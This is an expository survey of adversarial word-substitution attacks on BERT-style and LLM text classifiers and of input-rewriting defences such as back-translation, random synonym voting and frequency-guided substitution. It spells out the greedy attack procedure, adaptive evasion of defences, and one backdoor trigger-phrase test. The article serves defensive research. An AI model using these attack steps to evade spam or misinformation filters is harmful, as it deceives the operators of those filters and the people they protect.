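# Back-translation and masked-word refilling as defences against adversarial word substitutions

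## Word-substitution attacks and the idea of rewriting the input

Back-translation and mask refilling are two ways to protect a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, from people who reword a text so that it is put in the wrong category. Both rewrite the incoming text and leave the classifier unchanged. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back. Mask refilling hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. The classifier then labels the rewritten text. The rewriting is meant to remove the attacker's changes but keep the meaning. Spam filters and fake-news detectors are typical candidates for such protection because people can gain by evading them.

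A text classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. A classifier of film reviews might give 0.87 to "positive" and 0.13 to "negative"; its output changes once the second score passes 0.5. Most classifiers in this literature are versions of BERT that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of a single task. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its common size has about 110 million parameters.

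### How the attack works

A word-substitution attack is a search for a few word swaps, usually near-synonyms, that change the label given by the classifier under attack (the victim classifier) although a human reader would still give the old one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the usual baseline. A TextFooler attacker doesn't need to know the victim's parameters or training data, but must be able to submit texts and see the scores that come back.

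1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes one word at a time, resubmits the text and notes how far the score of the correct label falls. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of word *i* is F<sub>Y</sub>(X) − F<sub>Y</sub>(X without word *i*), where F<sub>Y</sub> is the score for Y. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. Function words such as "the" drop out of the ranking.
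2. List candidates for the most important word. The length of this list, K, is a setting of the attack; TextFooler takes up to 50 words of similar meaning.
3. Filter them. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacker also puts it into the sentence and compares old and new sentence with a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and drops the candidate if the two lie too far apart.
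4. Submit every version that remains. If any of them flips the label, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's score most and goes back to step 2 with the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses substitutes one word at a time and does not revisit earlier choices. Trying every combination is infeasible. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the number of possible rewordings as (M + 1)<sup>N</sup> − 1 for N words with M substitutes each, which is about 10<sup>34</sup> for a 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes per word. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries on sentences of that length. Much of this efficiency comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues swapped the same share of words but picked them at random,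 BERT still labelled 68.3% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) shows one attack swap by swap. The target was Llama-3-8B, a language model used as a sentiment classifier, and the main clause of the review was "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women". The score for "negative" started at 0.13. Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised it to 0.33, and changing "look" to "heed" raised it to 0.78, so the model now classified a favourable review as negative. This attack skips step 1 and picks its words at random. "A blithely serious heed at young women" is poor English, but few people would take it for a bad review.

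### Where the replacement words come from

Four attacks recur in tests of the two defences, and they differ mainly in step 2. TextFooler looks for candidates among word embeddings, which are vectors that place words of similar use near one another, and it uses a set further tuned to bring synonyms together. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and replaces names with other names of the same type. PWWS also finds the most damaging synonym for every word before it decides which words to replace first, based on both how much each word matters and how much damage its best synonym does. In a news item about South Korea, replacing only "nuclear" with "atomic" changed the label from science and technology, at 74% confidence,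 to world news, at 87%.

Neither an embedding table nor WordNet takes account of the sentence around the word. Jin and colleagues list an example among their own failures, in which a man "shows" ransom money in the original and the attack replaces "shows" with "testify". The other two attacks avoid this by taking candidates from a masked language model, which is a model, such as BERT, trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

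*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) runs BERT over the whole sentence with nothing hidden and takes the K most probable words at each position. Leaving the word visible keeps the predictions close to it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would have no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog". BERT also ranks antonyms highly, so the attack removes them when the task is sentiment classification. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word and has BERT fill the gap, or inserts a blank beside the word to add a new one. BERT can then replace a hidden "good" with "bad", and BAE relies on a sentence-similarity filter to catch such cases.

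The same review shows how the source of substitute words affects the text. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BERT classified both as negative. According to Yoo and Qi, embeddings tend to give real synonyms that may not fit the sentence, while masked language models give words that fit but may change the meaning.

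### Accuracy measures and datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that the classifier labels correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that it still labels correctly once the attack has run on them. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, normally the share of correctly labelled texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel. With this definition, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy, facing an attack that succeeds 20% of the time, has an after-attack accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

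Almost every test uses the same few datasets. MR and SST-2 contain single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. IMDB uses the same two labels for whole reviews. AG News sorts short news items into world, sports, business and science/technology. In MNLI, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise averages 21 words and the hypothesis 11, and attackers usually change only one of the two. The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against fine-tuned BERT.

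| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MNLI (hypothesis attacked) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

That is about three words in an MR sentence and thirteen in an IMDB review. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly further with fewer changes, reaching 10.6% on AG News after replacing 15.4% of the words.

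These numbers depend a lot on the attack's settings. Garg and Ramakrishnan also ran TextFooler against BERT on MR and found an after-attack accuracy of 30.7%, almost three times the figure in the table. A likely cause is that the filters differed in strictness; Yoo and Qi attribute the low success rates in their own tests to strict filters. After-attack accuracies from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which classifier or defence is better.

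Not every flipped label is a mistake by the classifier. Garg and Ramakrishnan had people judge the sentiment of original and attacked texts from three datasets. The judges matched the true label on 90 to 96% of the originals, but on only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions and about 85% of BAE's plain replacements. The swaps had presumably changed or blurred the meaning of some of the attacked texts on which the judges disagreed with the true label, and rewriting cannot recover a sentiment that a text no longer expresses.

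### Whether current classifiers are still vulnerable

Fine-tuned sentiment classifiers were still vulnerable to word-substitution attacks at the end of 2025. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compiled a dictionary of word swaps that had previously flipped the labels of film reviews, scored each swap, and applied the best ones to new texts. Against classifiers built on the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and its successors, the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27 queries. Six years of newer attacks had mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

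Word-substitution attacks also reduce the accuracy of large language models used as classifiers, but by less than they reduce BERT's. In experiments by Formento and colleagues, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.6% to 72.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 87.9% to 71.8% for Mistral-7B. The weak attack accounts for part of the difference from BERT. It could change at most five words and had no access to the model's probabilities, so it relied on confidence ratings in the model's output, given on a five-step verbal scale.

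More recent systems seem harder to fool with word substitutions. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a language model that returns a probability or a choice instead of text, using up to 256 queries per question. Synonym swaps turned 9.1% of its correct decisions into wrong ones, counting only swaps that left the right answer unchanged. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) found that word-level attacks prepared on stand-in models fooled fact-checking systems built on large language models at most 3.90% of the time.

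Model size is probably not the whole explanation. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a greedy word-swap search against a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On 49 of 50 texts the search found no swap worth making, which suggests that the detector relies on evidence spread over the whole text. In sentiment classification, by contrast, Li and colleagues noticed that a few swaps are enough to change the label even in long reviews, and concluded that the classifier relies on only a few words. How much a label depends on single words seems to matter at least as much as the model's age or size, although these experiments differ in too many respects to separate these effects. The need for a defence is clearest for small fine-tuned classifiers on tasks like sentiment, and most tests of rewriting use such classifiers.

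### Repairing the input

The idea of cleaning an input before classification comes from work on images, where the attacker adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for people to notice. JPEG compression removes some of this pattern along with other fine detail. Random resizing, padding or cropping shifts the picture, so a pattern computed for exact pixel positions no longer lines up. Diffusion purification, a later method, adds enough random noise to hide the pattern, then uses a generative model to remove noise step by step, ideally leaving a clean picture of the same object. All these methods rely on the attacker's change being slight compared with what the picture shows.

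Ren and colleagues point out that pixel values vary continuously while words are discrete tokens. A filter therefore cannot round "heed" back to "look" the way it can round off a small change in a pixel value. The attacker changes only a few words, but each change is large. An attacked MR sentence has about three substituted words and seventeen untouched ones, and the defender does not know which three were substituted. To repair the sentence, the defender has to replace whole words, and replacing an untouched word may do further damage.

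A rewriting defence is any method that changes the text before classification. The most literal kind uses a lookup. Enhos and colleagues treat every text as if it had been attacked and use their attack dictionary in reverse, undoing the swaps known to flip labels. This requires a list of the attacker's likely swaps. Back-translation and mask refilling don't need such a list, and each roughly resembles a defence used for images. Back-translation is a little like compression, because the text passes through a form that should keep the meaning but need not keep the wording. Mask refilling is closer to diffusion purification, because it destroys part of the input and has a model reconstruct it.

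The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the classifier rather than the input. The developer attacks the training texts, gives the altered versions their correct labels, and trains on both the original and altered texts. Yoo and Qi give the losses on the two sets equal weight. Before each pass through the data, they generate new attacked versions of a fifth of the training set. This lowered the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70%, and it usually helped against other word-substitution attacks. An early trial by Jin and colleagues had helped much less, raising BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%.

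Adversarial training is slow because the search for word substitutions has to run thousands of times. The faster attack that Yoo and Qi designed for adversarial training took about 6 seconds per IMDB review, and TextFooler took 17. Accuracy on clean text tended to fall when the attack took its candidate words from a masked language model. Adversarial training also requires the developer to be able to retrain the classifier. A rewriting defence does not, so it can protect a classifier that its operator can only query, such as one behind a commercial interface. However, it adds computing time for every incoming text, attacked or not, and may reword a harmless text in a way that makes the classifier mislabel it.

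## Why rewording an attacked text can restore the right label

A rewriting defence can restore the right label without recovering the words that the attacker replaced. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label flips, so the attacked text usually lies just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's output changes from one label to another. Weakening part of the attacker's change is then enough to move the text back across. Back-translation and mask refilling both depend on the text being this close to the boundary.

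### The margin and the overshoot

The margin is the distance between the classifier's score and the boundary. With two labels, a convenient unit is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. A score of 0 is a tie, +2.0 means the classifier gives the right label a probability of 88%, and −2.0 means it gives the wrong label 88%.

Suppose a favourable review scores +2.0 and each swap lowers the score by 0.8, regardless of the other swaps. After two swaps the score is +0.4 and the label is still positive. The third swap takes the score below zero, to −0.4, so the label flips and the attack stops. If rewriting neutralises any one of the three swaps, the score returns to +0.4 and the label to positive, even though two of the attacker's words are still in the text. If the attacker had continued to five swaps, the score would be −2.0. Neutralising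 one or two swaps would then raise it only to −1.2 or −0.4, so the defender would have to neutralise three.

Rewriting also changes words that the attacker never touched, and some of those were evidence for the right label. The label therefore comes back only if

effect removed > overshoot + damage done by the rewriting.

In the three-swap case, neutralising one swap raises the score by 0.8, to 0.4, so the label is restored only if the rewriter's other changes lower the score by less than 0.4. If the rewriter also turns "superb" into "decent", which lowers the score by 0.5, the score ends at −0.1 and the label stays wrong.

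Real classifiers don't add up words this neatly, but part of the argument still holds. The classifier gave the right label just before the last swap, so reversing that swap must restore it, and the overshoot can't be larger than that swap's effect. The last swap is also often mild. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE choose it for closeness to the original, while PWWS does not.

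Attacked texts tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to detect them from the classifier's confidence alone, treating low confidence as a sign of attack. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts, this detector caught 95.2% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and 64.0% on SST-2. They then made the attack keep searching until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label, a log-odds score of −2.2. The same detector caught only 82.0% of these texts on AG News and 31.2% on SST-2.

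The longer search only slightly reduced how well the attacks preserved meaning. On SST-2, people rated meaning preservation at an average of 3.96 out of 5 for the ordinary attacks and 3.90 for the extended ones. Standard attack programs stop just past the decision boundary, but an attacker who expects a rewriting defence can make the search go further. The same is possible against a large language model. When Formento and colleagues let their search continue past the boundary, the label flipped after two swaps, and later swaps raised the wrong label's probability further.

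### Why the original words need not come back

An attacked sentence from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this account. The paper reports a PWWS attack against RoBERTa on "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the output went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. In log-odds, that is a fall from +6.9 to about −0.25, just past the decision boundary at 0. DISP, a trained word-repair system, then changed "impertinent" to "little" and left "odoriferous" alone. The classifier returned to positive, at 79.3%, even though "little" is not a synonym of "smart".

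A rewriter can restore the right label without knowing which words are suspicious, because the attacker chose synonyms for the harm they do to the classifier's score. At every position but the last, TextFooler keeps the most harmful candidate on its list, so a new random draw from that list will usually do less harm. Ordinary text contains no words chosen this way, so random rewording mostly adds noise to its score, which doesn't change the label when the margin is comfortable.

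A second explanation is that the swaps depend on one another. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) argue that the attacker chooses each swap to suit the words already in place, so changing almost any word can upset the combination. In their example, TextFooler had changed the label of a news item about a browser flaw from science and technology (99.0%) to world news (54.2%). They randomly reworded the attacked item many times and added up the scores, which gave science and technology 93.6%. None of the reworded copies matched the original, and one contained the phrase "blue users at risk". Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has yet cleanly separated their effects.

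The kind of rewording seems to matter less than whether it changes the harmful words. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an anomaly detector to locate suspicious words, then found that masking, deleting or refilling them exposed attacks about equally well.

A second attack can also restore the right label. In *The Best Defense is Attack*, Yang and Li (2023) ran PWWS on texts that their detector had flagged, this time searching for swaps that would change the wrong label. This restored the right label for 92 to 99% of the correctly flagged texts. With only two labels, any change from the wrong label restores the right one, but one of their datasets had ten topics, so a change could have produced any of nine labels. The attacked texts were evidently still closest to the boundary they had just crossed, so the second attack usually moved them back across it. Yang and Li had also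 trained their classifier on attacked texts, which probably made the repair easier.

### How much random rewording achieves

If the margin account is right, even crude rewording should restore the right label to many attacked texts. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 AG News items that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. They replaced a random 40% of the words with a marker for "unknown word". The network still labelled over 90% of the clean items correctly, and it now also labelled about half of the attacked ones correctly. Replacing words with random synonyms instead worked better on both clean and attacked items.

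Their full method, Randomized Substitution and Vote, has three steps.

1. Make 25 copies of the text. In each, replace 60% of the words (80% for long reviews) with random synonyms from WordNet and from word embeddings. The most frequent words, such as "the", stay as they are.
2. Classify all the copies and add up the scores for each label.
3. If the label with the highest total differs from the label of the unaltered text, treat the text as attacked and output the new label.

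The table gives the results for BERT. Yahoo! Answers is a set of short texts sorted into ten topics.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with the method | After TextFooler, without → with | After PWWS, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.6% | 61.3% → 92.5% | 74.9% → 91.3% |
| IMDB | 91.9% → 92.1% | 9.5% → 89.1% | 26.7% → 88.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7% → 75.8% | 17.9% → 71.6% | 25.6% → 68.7% |

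Against TextFooler, the method recovered between 91% and 97% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and accuracy on unattacked text fell by less than one point. The attacks on AG News were mild, so the IMDB and Yahoo! results are more informative. In all of these tests, Wang and colleagues prepared the attacked texts against the undefended classifier, so the attacker could not adapt to the rewording.

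Hauser and colleagues tried a similar scheme, with eight copies and 40% of the words swapped, but lost more clean accuracy. On AG News, the defence cut TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT from 85.0% to 10.3%, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.6% to 87.9%. The rewording probably did more damage because they drew replacements from a looser set of related words. When they first trained BERT on randomly reworded texts to get it used to such changes, clean accuracy under the defence recovered to 93.8% and the success rate fell to 3.9%.

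They also tested masking random words without refilling them. With the retrained BERT on AG News, masking 5% of the words reversed 63% of the successful attacks and left clean accuracy at 93.6%. Masking 30% reversed only 50%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.3%. More masking must have removed more of the attacker's words, but past a certain point the damage grew faster than the benefit.

Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, report what appear to be the largest gains. They split each IMDB review into sentences, made seven copies of every sentence and applied five random changes to each copy. Each change was a spelling correction, a random synonym substitution or a deletion. The classifier labelled every copy separately, and the majority label became the label for the review. Accuracy rose from 1% to 83.2% on reviews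 attacked with TextFooler, from 0% to 81.8% with PWWS and from 33% to 80.8% with BAE. Without the defence, accuracy on clean reviews was 80%.

These numbers are weak evidence for rewording. Swenor and Kalita attacked one BERT classifier but ran the defence with a different, ready-made sentiment classifier. They did not report the second classifier's accuracy on the attacked reviews without rewording, and it may have been high. In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) made attacked IMDB reviews against one network and tested them on another of a different design, and only 20 to 31% fooled the second network too. Swapping the classifier could therefore account for much of the gain. The samples were also small, at most 100 reviews per attack, and the results were unstable. On reviews attacked with BAE, going from seven copies per sentence to ten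 lowered accuracy from 79% to 50%.

Dong and colleagues' own repairs are better evidence. They reworded suspected texts with synonyms or by translating them into other languages and back, then took a vote, and restored about 80% of the attacked texts. They give the same explanation, that an attack changes a text just enough to cross the classifier's decision boundary.

### Attackers tend to choose rare words

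Attacks tend to replace words with ones that are rarer in the classifier's training data, a useful clue that random rewording does not use. Mozes and colleagues found that, for PWWS on IMDB, the typical replaced word had occurred about 1,000 times in that data and its substitute about 80 times. The pattern held for all four attacks they tried on both of their sentiment datasets. *Less is More* (2023) later examined six attacks on three types of classifier and found that word frequency fell in 91% of the attacked texts.

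Rare words help the attacker because the classifier has learned little about them. Hauser and colleagues identified the AG News category in which each word was relatively most common. This matched the text's true category for 67% of the words that TextFooler removed and 25% of the words it inserted. With four categories, 25% is the rate expected by chance. On this measure, TextFooler removes evidence for the right label more than it adds evidence for a wrong one. Replacing an inserted word with a more common synonym can restore some of the lost evidence.

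Mozes and colleagues used this clue to build a defence called frequency-guided substitution. It replaces every word below a set frequency with its most common near-synonym, if that is more common than the word itself. It happened to change "impertinent" and "odoriferous" back to "smart" and "sweet", and confidence returned to 99.9%. On texts attacked with PWWS, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4% on IMDB and from 57.4% to 78.2% on SST-2. On clean texts, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. A cruder version, which replaced only words missing from the training data and picked the replacements at random, did much worse. For a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy after PWWS from 10.2% to 27.4%, compared with 70.2% for frequency guidance.

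Word rarity is a less reliable clue for some attacks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on AG News, the frequency method detected 82% of TextFooler's texts but only 65% of BAE's, at a 10% false-alarm rate. They attribute such failures to attacks that don't rely on rare words. That explanation doesn't fit well with Hauser and colleagues' finding that BAE's substitutes on AG News were even rarer than TextFooler's. A likelier reason is that BAE's words are often not synonyms of the originals, so replacing them with more common synonyms doesn't restore the original meaning.

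A fixed rule is also easy to avoid. An attacker could get around the frequency method by keeping to common words. When Wang and colleagues let TextFooler query the defended convolutional network during its search, accuracy with the frequency method fell to 50.7%, from 77.5% on texts prepared in advance. Accuracy with Randomized Substitution and Vote fell only from 86.0% to 85.0%, although Wang and colleagues suspect that its changing scores made good swaps harder to find.

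### When the swap has changed the meaning

All of this assumes that the attacked text still deserves its original label, which Hauser and colleagues doubt. They showed crowdworkers 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

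Most attacked texts contain several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share *p* of swaps is valid and swaps are independent, a text with *i* swaps is valid with probability *p<sup>i</sup>*. For TextFooler, *p* is 0.24, so a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they estimated that 96 to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole texts for this estimate, and the swaps in a text are not actually independent, but Hauser and colleagues expect that a direct count would find even fewer attacks that preserve meaning.

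This standard is too strict for a defender, who only cares whether the correct label has changed. Yin and colleagues asked people to judge this. Combining their figures with their detector's hit rates suggests that about a fifth of TextFooler's texts on SST-2, and nearly two fifths of BAE's, had changed sentiment. Some of these apparent changes will be ordinary disagreement between readers, but in one BAE text "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen".

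The classifier is right to call the second version negative. A defence that changed the output back to "positive" would introduce an error, but the usual tests would count it as a success because they treat the original label as correct. If the sentiment really has changed in a fifth of the attacked texts, a perfect defence should score about 80% on the full attacked set, and a higher score would not be an improvement.

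### Conditions to check before relying on a rewrite

Whether rewording is likely to help a particular classifier depends on six things, most of which a developer can check on a sample of attacked texts.

- The attacker changed few words. TextFooler replaced an average of 16% of the words in the Yelp restaurant reviews that Hauser and colleagues used, and 24% in AG News items. About a quarter of the attacked Yelp reviews differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% of the news items.
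- The overshoot is small. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label shows this directly. It is worth repeating the test with an attack that carries on to 90% confidence, since that takes only a small change to the attack program.
- The text contains other evidence for the right label. A long review usually repeats its verdict, but a single sentence may depend on one adjective. Yang and Li found that earlier repair methods, including random substitution and frequency guidance, did poorly on short texts.
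- The replacements are unusual words, which a rewriter will tend to smooth away. BERT-Attack is the exception among the common attacks: its median substitute on AG News had occurred 344 times in training, compared with 18 for TextFooler's.
- The label depends on what the text means. Topic and sentiment should survive a paraphrase. Authorship, or whether a machine wrote the text, may not, because a translation system or language model replaces the very style that the classifier is judging.
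- The rewriter is unlikely to choose the attacker's words again. Against BERT-Attack or BAE, a defender who refills masked words with BERT is drawing on much the same list as the attacker.

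## Translating the text into another language and back

The intermediate language in back-translation is called the pivot language. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a paper on Hindi text, defines the operation as two translations in a row:

T(S) = F<sub>L2→L1</sub>(F<sub>L1→L2</sub>(S))

Here S is the text, L1 is its original language, L2 is the pivot language and F is the translation system. Used as a defence, the procedure works as follows.

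1. Split the text into sentences. Most translation models learned from single sentences and may drop content from longer passages.
2. Translate each sentence into the pivot language.
3. Translate each result back and join the sentences up again.
4. Submit the new text to the classifier and output its label. The original wording plays no further part.
5. If there are several pivot languages, repeat steps 2 to 4 for each one and output the label that most of the versions receive.

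Misspellings need separate treatment because translation systems often copy strings they don't recognise. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, give an example from TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps. TextBugger had split "banana" into "ban ana" and "week" into "w eek", and back-translation repaired neither. Some defenders therefore run a spelling corrector before translating.

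### Why the wording changes

Near-synonyms in one language often share a single translation in another. For example, "beautiful", "lovely" and "gorgeous" can all become "schön" in German. The German sentence then doesn't show which of these words the original used. The system that translates it back into English learned to produce probable sentences, so it usually outputs a common word that fits.

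*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an unattacked review of an Indian musical. Translating the review into another language and back changed "gorgeous" to "beautiful", "blends" to "combines", and "exquisitely" to "in an exquisite way".

Translation systems' preference for common words helps the defender because attackers tend to insert rare ones. *TextShelter* (2025), which describes a defence that ends with a round trip through Chinese, gives this as a reason for using translation. The result resembles the frequency-guided substitution of Mozes and colleagues, but a translation system also uses the rest of the sentence, so it may replace a word that doesn't fit the context with one that does.

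Two kinds of substitute are likely to survive back-translation. The first has a close relative in the pivot language. For example, "impertinent" is spelled the same in French and can easily come back unchanged. The second differs in meaning from the original word. If the attacker has changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", an accurate translation will still contain the word for "bad".

### One attacked sentence

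Bhandari and Chen give the example of a favourable review of a film directed by Byler. TextFooler replaced four words in the review, which changed BERT's label from positive to negative. After back-translation, BERT labelled the review positive again.

| Original | After TextFooler | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| irresistible | gargantuan | giant |
| languid | lolling | lolling |
| romanticism | melodrama | melodrama |
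| reveals | betrays | betrays |
| sultry evening | sultry evening | sensual afternoon |
| retiring | retiring | outgoing |

Three of the attacker's four words survived translation. The fourth, "gargantuan", came back as "giant", which is more common but no closer in meaning to "irresistible". The pivot language was probably Spanish, in which "tarde" can mean either afternoon or evening. "Melodrama" is also a Spanish word, so it was easy to translate in both directions.

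The original label may have been restored because "giant" lowered the score less than "gargantuan" did. But back-translation also changed words that TextFooler had left alone, and it reversed the meaning of one by replacing "retiring" with "outgoing". "Outgoing" may well count as more favourable, so the repair could be partly luck.

Many attacked texts are simpler to repair because only one word has been changed. Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) report in *CHECKHARD* that this was true of 49.7% of attacked SST-2 texts. In one such example from Bhandari and Chen, TextFooler changed "exceptionally well acted" to "exceptionally opportune acted", and the round trip produced "exceptionally timely performed". BERT classified that as positive, although "timely" is not a synonym of "well".

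Nguyen-Son and colleagues give a similar example, "A warm, laughable, charter film", which PWWS had made from "A warm, funny, engaging film". When they replaced "charter" with similar words, the classifier's label often changed. Replacing "film", which PWWS had not altered, did not affect the label.

### Near and distant pivot languages

A pivot language distant from English forces more rewording because it shares fewer words with English and its grammar requires the translation system to restructure the sentence. This should replace more of the attacker's words, but it also increases the risk of changing the meaning.

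*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of text damaged by round trips through Chinese with NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual translation model. One SST-2 sentence praises Juliette Binoche for the "pale, dark beauty and characteristic warmth" she brings to the role of Sand. The back-translated sentence mentions a young girl named "Sand" and contains no praise. The one-word text "tenaska", a name, came back as "Fish". Even when the content survives, a round trip through Chinese can change the text in regular ways. According to *Kallima* (2022), it tends to turn other tenses into the present and to correct prepositions.

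In the only direct comparison of pivot languages as a defence, the language closer to English worked better. *TextShelter* found that translating AG News items through Italian preserved their meaning better and restored more labels than translating them through Japanese. The test covered only one small classifier, one close language and one distant language, so it isn't conclusive. Despite this result, the paper's main experiments use Chinese.

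The label of a short opinionated text may depend on one adjective, so a similar language such as Spanish or German seems the safer pivot to try first. A distant pivot is less risky for a long news item.

### Beam search, sampling and the choice of translator

Translation programs normally use beam search. At each step the program keeps the few most probable partial translations, and at the end it outputs the most probable complete one. The same input always gives the same output, usually in common words, which helps the defender, but an attacker who can query the system faces a defence that doesn't change between queries. Sampling instead draws each word at random according to its probability, so each round trip can give a different text, but some will be poor translations.

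Back-translation through a single pivot language can also produce varied rewrites without sampling word by word. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes round trips through French with a mixture of experts, a translation model whose parts learn to translate the same sentence differently. The paper tested this against a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data and later uses it to control the label. Back-translation cut the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 42.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.8%. A paraphrasing model that reworded the English directly did worse. These numbers don't carry over to word substitutions, since a trigger phrase is a different kind of target, but the loss on clean text is a reason for caution about more varied rewrites.

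Most defenders have used small, dedicated translation models. Bhandari and Chen chose OPUS-MT, a free collection of about 1,200 models that run on an ordinary graphics card. Researchers still use it. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) describes translating text into German and back with OPUS-MT, in this case to disguise machine-written text. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reformulation is All You Need* that a large language model, GPT-4o, can also do this round-trip translation from a prompt.

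Large language models can process a whole review at once and usually write better English, but they may not defend better. Back-translation works partly by losing the difference between words like "gargantuan" and "giant", which a more careful translator may preserve. But a weak translator also loses information the classifier needs. None of these papers tests both kinds of translator on the same attacked texts, which is the only way to show which effect is larger.

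### How many labels one round trip restores

Bhandari and Chen made the most detailed measurement of back-translation alone, first presented at a workshop in 2022. They drew 1,000 film-review sentences from MR and ran six attacks against a BERT classifier. Four of the attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and an earlier one by Kuleshov and colleagues) swap words, DeepWordBug misspells them, and TextBugger does both. They then used OPUS-MT to translate the attacked texts into Spanish, German and French and back, and checked whether BERT's label changed back to the original.

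On average over the six attacks, more than 66% of the attacked texts lost their effect when back-translated through at least one of the three pivot languages. Back-translation worked most often on TextFooler's texts and least often on BAE's. Bhandari and Chen conclude that it is an effective defence against existing attacks and needs little computation, though they also built an attack that evades it by testing every candidate on the translator.

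The 66% figure overstates how often a defender would recover the right label, because it includes texts that only one pivot language restores. Suppose an attacked positive review is classified as positive after translation through Spanish, but as negative after translation through German or French. Bhandari and Chen count this review among the 66%, but a defender who doesn't know the right label has no reason to trust the Spanish version over the other two. A majority vote would output "negative", the attacker's label. With three pivots and two labels, voting restores the right label only if at least two pivots do, and Bhandari and Chen note that the share of restored texts falls as the required number of pivots rises.

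A defender could instead reverse the label whenever any pivot disagrees with it. This would capture the full 66%, but it would also reverse the labels of some unattacked texts. If each pivot changed the label of 5% of these texts, and the three rarely affected the same ones, the rule would reverse almost 15% of their labels. Bhandari and Chen don't report accuracy on unattacked texts, so the rule's actual effect on them is unknown.

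A second experiment in the same paper better shows the effect of translating through a single language. The paper reports TextFooler's "performance" against each language separately, which most likely means the share of attacked texts that still fool BERT after being translated into that language and back.

| Pivot | Still fools BERT | Label restored |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| German | 52.0% | 48.0% |
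| French | 50.8% | 49.2% |

On this reading, a single round trip repairs about half of TextFooler's texts, and TextFooler is the attack that back-translation handles best.

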